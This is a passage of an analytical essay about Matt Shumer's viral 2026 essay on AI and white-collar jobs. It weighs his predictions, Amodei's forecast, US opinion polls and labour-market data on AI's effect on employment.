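The essay had 39.7 million views on 10 February, according to *Something Big Is Happening*, SeanZoR's (2026) summary of it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Two days later it had 76.5 million, a figure SFist (2026) took from X, and Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives more than 80 million. On 10 February, likes equalled 0.15% of views and reposts 0.03%, roughly a quarter of the rates for Coxon's post. But people had bookmarked the essay about 107,000 times, eight times as often as they had reposted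 it. This suggests that many people meant to read it later, which makes sense for an essay of nearly 5,000 words that includes career advice.

### Salesman or messenger?

In the essay, Shumer tells readers to pay $20 a month for the best version of Claude or ChatGPT and to follow him on X for advice about new models. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* collected reactions to the essay. Tim Rice of the conservative Daily Wire mocked Shumer, who sells AI tools, for warning that buying them is the only way out. Rice's colleague Matt Walsh called the essay "a really good article" and expected AI to wipe out millions of jobs.

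Shumer has a commercial interest. His company makes HyperWrite, an AI writing assistant, and TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026) reports that he also backs AI infrastructure companies. The subscriptions he recommended were for other companies' products, which slightly weakens the charge of direct advertising. His record is a better reason for caution. Wikipedia's article quotes *Guardian* journalists who recalled that he once announced the "top open-source model", "which it was not".

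Newsletter writer Haley Nahman describes in *#256* reading the essay in bed with "my chest tightening" and learning of that record only afterward. M.G. Siegler, a more sympathetic reader, thought the essay succeeded because it was digestible. Siegler's own forecast, given in the subtitle of *Love It If We Made It*, is that AI will disrupt work and people will adapt.

Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, agreed that AI had become very capable but disliked the tone. In *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), they argue that a pandemic comparison is bound to frighten people and that frightened people miss opportunities. They list people whom AI has already helped, including a father who used Gemini to research his son's illness. These cases show that AI is useful to individuals, but they have little bearing on whether a law firm will need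 as many junior lawyers, because a tool can help everyone who uses it and still let an employer hire fewer of them.

Shumer defended the essay by saying that people deserve to know "even if there is a 20% chance of this happening", as quoted in Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him*. A 20% chance of losing your income is a good reason to build up savings. But Shumer did not mention 20% in the essay, where he wrote that no work done at a computer is safe in the medium term. He was more careful in interviews, which few of the people who saw the essay will have heard. He told TBPN that junior lawyers face a near-term risk while partners may thrive.

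### How the predictions stand

The most precise prediction is about how much AI can do without help. METR, an independent evaluator, measures this by the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled human would need for them. According to SeanZoR's summary, Shumer cited a length of nearly five hours for the best model of November 2025 and said it was doubling about every seven months, perhaps speeding up to every four. He extended the trend and expected AI to work alone for days within a year, for weeks within two years and on month-long projects within three.

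Those doubling times would give between 16 and 40 hours by November 2026. METR reported up to 27 hours for public models that month, on new and harder tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. That is more than three working days, so the first prediction came true about three months early. If the doubling time stays at METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months, models will reach a working month in the autumn of 2027, well over a year ahead of Shumer's schedule.

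Gary Marcus called the essay "weaponized hype" and made two objections that still apply. Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, pointed out that Shumer had not mentioned METR's 50% success rate, or that the tasks are about coding and not work in general. An employer can't hand an accountant's job to a system that fails half the time unless somebody checks its work. (Checking may take fewer people than doing the job did, so this delays the loss of jobs more than it prevents it.)

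It is harder to judge whether other professions will follow programming. The essay explains that the labs focused on coding first because better code helps them build better AI, and implies that other fields are next. But a model can run a program to check at once whether it works, while most office work, such as a legal strategy before a trial, can't be tested that way.

Shumer's other forecasts are too vague to test. He wrote that the capability for "massive disruption" could arrive by the end of 2026 but would take time to spread through the economy, so normal unemployment that December would not prove him wrong.

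### Amodei's forecast and its changing wording

Shumer's most quotable number came from Dario Amodei, who told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The middle of that range is close to the 2020 peak in unemployment.

Amodei's forecast of job losses became more certain and broader as others repeated it. Shumer's essay changed his "could" to "will." The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* left out "entry-level" and reported that he had said half of all white-collar jobs were at risk, a far larger group.

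By then Amodei had softened his message. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, dates the change to May 2026. According to The Decoder, Amodei now presents automation as multiplying what workers can produce. Sam Altman had warned in 2025 that whole categories of jobs could vanish, but he later said "I'm delighted to be wrong about this", because fewer entry-level office jobs had disappeared than he expected.

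Making workers more productive can add or remove jobs, depending on how much demand for their work grows. The number of jobs in a trade is the amount of work customers want divided by the amount each employee can do. If AI doubles what a paralegal can do and cheaper legal work raises demand by 50%, the trade needs 25% fewer paralegals. If demand triples instead, it needs 50% more.

The Decoder links the softer tone to the companies' coming share sales. Executives who sell AI can gain from either message, so the change of tone is weak evidence about jobs. The labour data are more useful. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, examined them in July and found no material rise in US unemployment from AI. Fortune treats this as a rebuttal of Amodei, but McCrory was describing what had happened so far, and the five years in Amodei's warning run until May 2030.

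### What Americans expect

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the summer of 2025, 67% already thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created, according to Marist Poll's *AI Use, September 2025* (2025). CBS News (2026) asked a similar question in May 2026, and Quinnipiac and Gallup have each asked their own versions more than once.

| Poll | Date | Question | Expect fewer jobs |
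|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | April 2025 | Will advances in AI decrease or increase job opportunities, or make little difference? | 56% |
| Marist Poll | 17–21 July 2025 | Will AI create more jobs than it eliminates, or eliminate more than it creates? | 67% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March 2026 | Same as in April 2025 | 70% |
| CBS News | 13–15 May 2026 | Will AI increase, decrease or not affect the number of jobs in the US? | 65% |
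| Gallup | 2026 | What will AI do to the number of US jobs over the next ten years? | 79% |

None of these questions measures how many jobs people expect AI to remove, so someone who expects it to remove one job in a hundred gives the same answer as someone who expects it to remove half. Marist also offered no middle option, which meant people who expected little change had to pick a side or decline to answer.

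Quinnipiac's figure rose by 14 points in eleven months. The warnings may have contributed, since the first poll came a month before Amodei's forecast and the second six weeks after Shumer's essay. But some people may have drawn their own conclusions from using AI, as the share of Americans who had used it for research also rose by 14 points, from 37% to 51%. Gallup's series moved much less, from 75% in 2024 to 73% and then 79%.

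Two polls found opposite results on whether young adults are more pessimistic than older adults about jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Generation Z (adults born from 1997 on) was the most pessimistic generation, with 81% expecting fewer jobs. In the CBS News poll two months later, adults under 30 were the least pessimistic age group, at 57%. The difference is too large to be due to chance. CBS News (2026) suggested that young people may be less worried because they know AI better, while a Quinnipiac researcher observed that the generation most familiar with AI was the least hopeful about jobs.

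The polling methods may explain part of the gap. Quinnipiac's interviewers phone people at random. CBS News used YouGov's online panel, where a few young respondents clicking carelessly would inflate unusual answers such as "increase", which 21% of under-30s chose. Gallup's result falls between the two, with 75% of 18- to 29-year-olds expecting fewer jobs, slightly below the 79% for all adults. The change over time is clearer than the difference by age. A year earlier, 62% of young adults expected fewer jobs, and the share expecting AI to add jobs has since fallen from 14% to 5%.

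In the CBS News poll, 78% said AI companies are trying to get people to use AI to replace human workers. A smaller share, 65%, expected jobs to decrease, so at least 13% saw replacing workers as a company aim without expecting fewer jobs overall. Respondents could name several aims, and 71% said the companies were trying to advance science and medicine, so at least 49% chose both aims.

People outside the United States have also grown more worried about their own jobs. The consulting firm Mercer surveyed 12,000 people worldwide for its 2026 report and found that 40% of employees feared losing their job to AI, up from 28% in 2024, according to the Miami Herald. Mercer advises companies on managing staff, so it benefits somewhat if the subject seems urgent.

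### Other people's jobs and one's own

American workers are much less worried about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In March 2026, 30% of employed people told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete. White-collar and blue-collar workers were as likely as everyone else to expect fewer jobs, so the gap does not exist simply because retired people are more pessimistic.

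| Group | AI will mean fewer jobs | Concerned about own job (employed people only) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 30% |
| Democrats | 78% | 24% |
| Republicans | 61% | 26% |
| Generation Z | 81% | 26% |
| Baby boomers | 66% | 35% |
| White-collar workers | 71% | 32% |
| Blue-collar workers | 73% | 22% |
| College graduates | 73% | 30% |
| Other adults | 68% | 30% |

Psychologists would suspect that people are too optimistic about themselves, the same bias that leads most drivers to think they are better than average. The figures are consistent with that but don't prove it. If everyone correctly believed that AI would remove one job in ten, 100% would expect fewer jobs and 90% could correctly expect to keep theirs. To detect excessive optimism, a pollster would have to ask people what share of all jobs will go and how likely they are to lose their own. If workers thought on average that 20%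 of jobs would go but put their own risk at 8%, they couldn't all be right.

Real differences in exposure to AI explain some of the pattern. Nearly half of white-collar workers use AI to do their job, compared with 18% of blue-collar workers, and white-collar workers are more likely to worry about losing their job. But graduates and other workers are equally worried, even though 50% of graduates use AI at work and only 22% of other workers do. People in households earning over $200,000 use AI the most and worry the least. They may have less reason to worry if they are senior enough for AI to do the work they used to give to junior colleagues.

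Media coverage and politics probably shape people's answers about jobs in general. Democrats are 17 points more likely than Republicans to expect fewer jobs, but the two groups are about equally worried about their own jobs. People know their own work from experience, but they rely on what they read and whom they trust to judge the rest of the economy. The groups are small, since Quinnipiac interviewed only 800 employed adults, but chance is unlikely to explain why a 17-point gap disappears when people are asked about their own jobs.

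Coverage can't be the whole explanation, however, because concern about people's own jobs is rising too. It stood at 21% in April 2025, when Quinnipiac University Poll announced that workers didn't think their own jobs would disappear. It rose nine points in a year, so that claim is becoming less true.

Generation Z reports the most fear for jobs in general but relatively little for its own. These answers can be consistent, because Quinnipiac asked only people who already had a job about obsolescence. A 22-year-old waiter who hopes to become an analyst, for example, can feel safe in the restaurant job and still despair about the career.

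### What programmers think

The strongest reason to listen to Shumer was that he said AI had already taken over the technical part of his own job. Other programmers were less sure. Harry Khachatrian, a computer engineer who reviews films for the *Washington Examiner*, wrote that AI helps in certain areas but isn't replacing senior engineers. Marcus quotes a friend, a skilled programmer, who mostly agreed with Shumer that something had changed, and that you can now describe a program and "sometimes!" get the right answer. The friend thought answers that were nearly right made the tools more dangerous, because people stop checking.

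These are individual opinions from people with a reason to comment. Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, surveyed a much larger sample in 2025, and nearly two thirds of developers said AI was not a threat to their job. They answered before the AI agents of 2026, so the share may well be lower now. Senior engineers can also be right that their own jobs are safe even if their firms have stopped hiring junior engineers.

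### When people hear a forecast

Jobs were the most compelling theme in the Seismic Foundation's message test, but people can find a message compelling without changing their views. In three survey experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang gave American workers information about the jobs that automation had already taken and was expected to take. The workers became more convinced that automation threatened American jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change.

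The experiments took place before ChatGPT, when automation mostly meant robots in factories, so people who use a chatbot every day might respond differently. Still, the result resembles polling on extinction, which found that many people accept the danger without changing their political priorities.

Young people may be changing their plans instead. According to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported by Business Standard in October 2026, undergraduate enrolment in US computing programmes fell by more than 12% that autumn, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Over two years, enrolment in computing programmes fell by 18% at undergraduate level and 27% at graduate level.

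Choosing a degree is a far more serious commitment than answering a poll, but the figures don't isolate the effect of warnings about AI. Students may also have heard from older friends who couldn't find work, and graduate programmes depend heavily on foreign students, who have other reasons to stay away. The drop reflects what students expect and doesn't confirm that programming jobs are disappearing. If students are too pessimistic, the few who still enrol could be in demand.

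### What the labour data support

The best evidence supporting young adults' fears comes from the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Using records from the payroll company ADP, they found that employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen relative to that of other workers. The first version of their paper, in August 2025, put the relative fall at 13% for people aged 22 to 25. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the researchers had extended the data to April 2026 and the effect had not faded.

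Brynjolfsson has checked the obvious alternative explanations. High interest rates should have hurt trades such as construction most, but those have the least exposure to AI. The pattern also holds when he accounts for remote work and when he excludes the whole technology sector, so it isn't just a result of earlier overhiring at software firms. Employment has grown in occupations and career stages where AI adds to what people can do. This evidence doesn't come from an experiment, so some other change that hit the same young people at the same time could still be responsible, but it would have to fit all of these findings.

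This finding and McCrory's are compatible. The US labour force has about 170 million people. If AI kept 500,000 young people out of office jobs and all of them counted as unemployed, the national rate would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points, which normal fluctuations could easily hide. Many would not count as unemployed, because they would stay at university or take work in a café. Although the national rate is a good test of Amodei's 10–20% figure, it does not reliably show whether graduates can find a first job.

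Other popular figures are weaker. The Miami Herald reports that employers cited AI for nearly 55,000 US layoffs in 2025, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Some of those employers may have blamed AI rather than admit to falling sales, and the count leaves out people whom firms never hired. The same article cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate that AI can already do work equal to 11.7% of the US labour market. That estimate measures what AI could do, but firms can take years to reorganise around a new tool, or decide that they still need the people.

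Call centres are a better place to look for actual losses, because chatbots compete directly with the staff. In October 2026, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Call-centre workers therefore have some reason to worry, although a fall of that size over nearly three years is far from a collapse. In the Philippines, one of the industry's main hubs, contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the trade association, as reported by The Straits Times.

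Shumer's essay centres on the fear that displaced workers will have nowhere to go because AI will be learning the next job too. The data do not yet test this. Revelio found that in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the call-centre workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Much of that work is also done at a screen.
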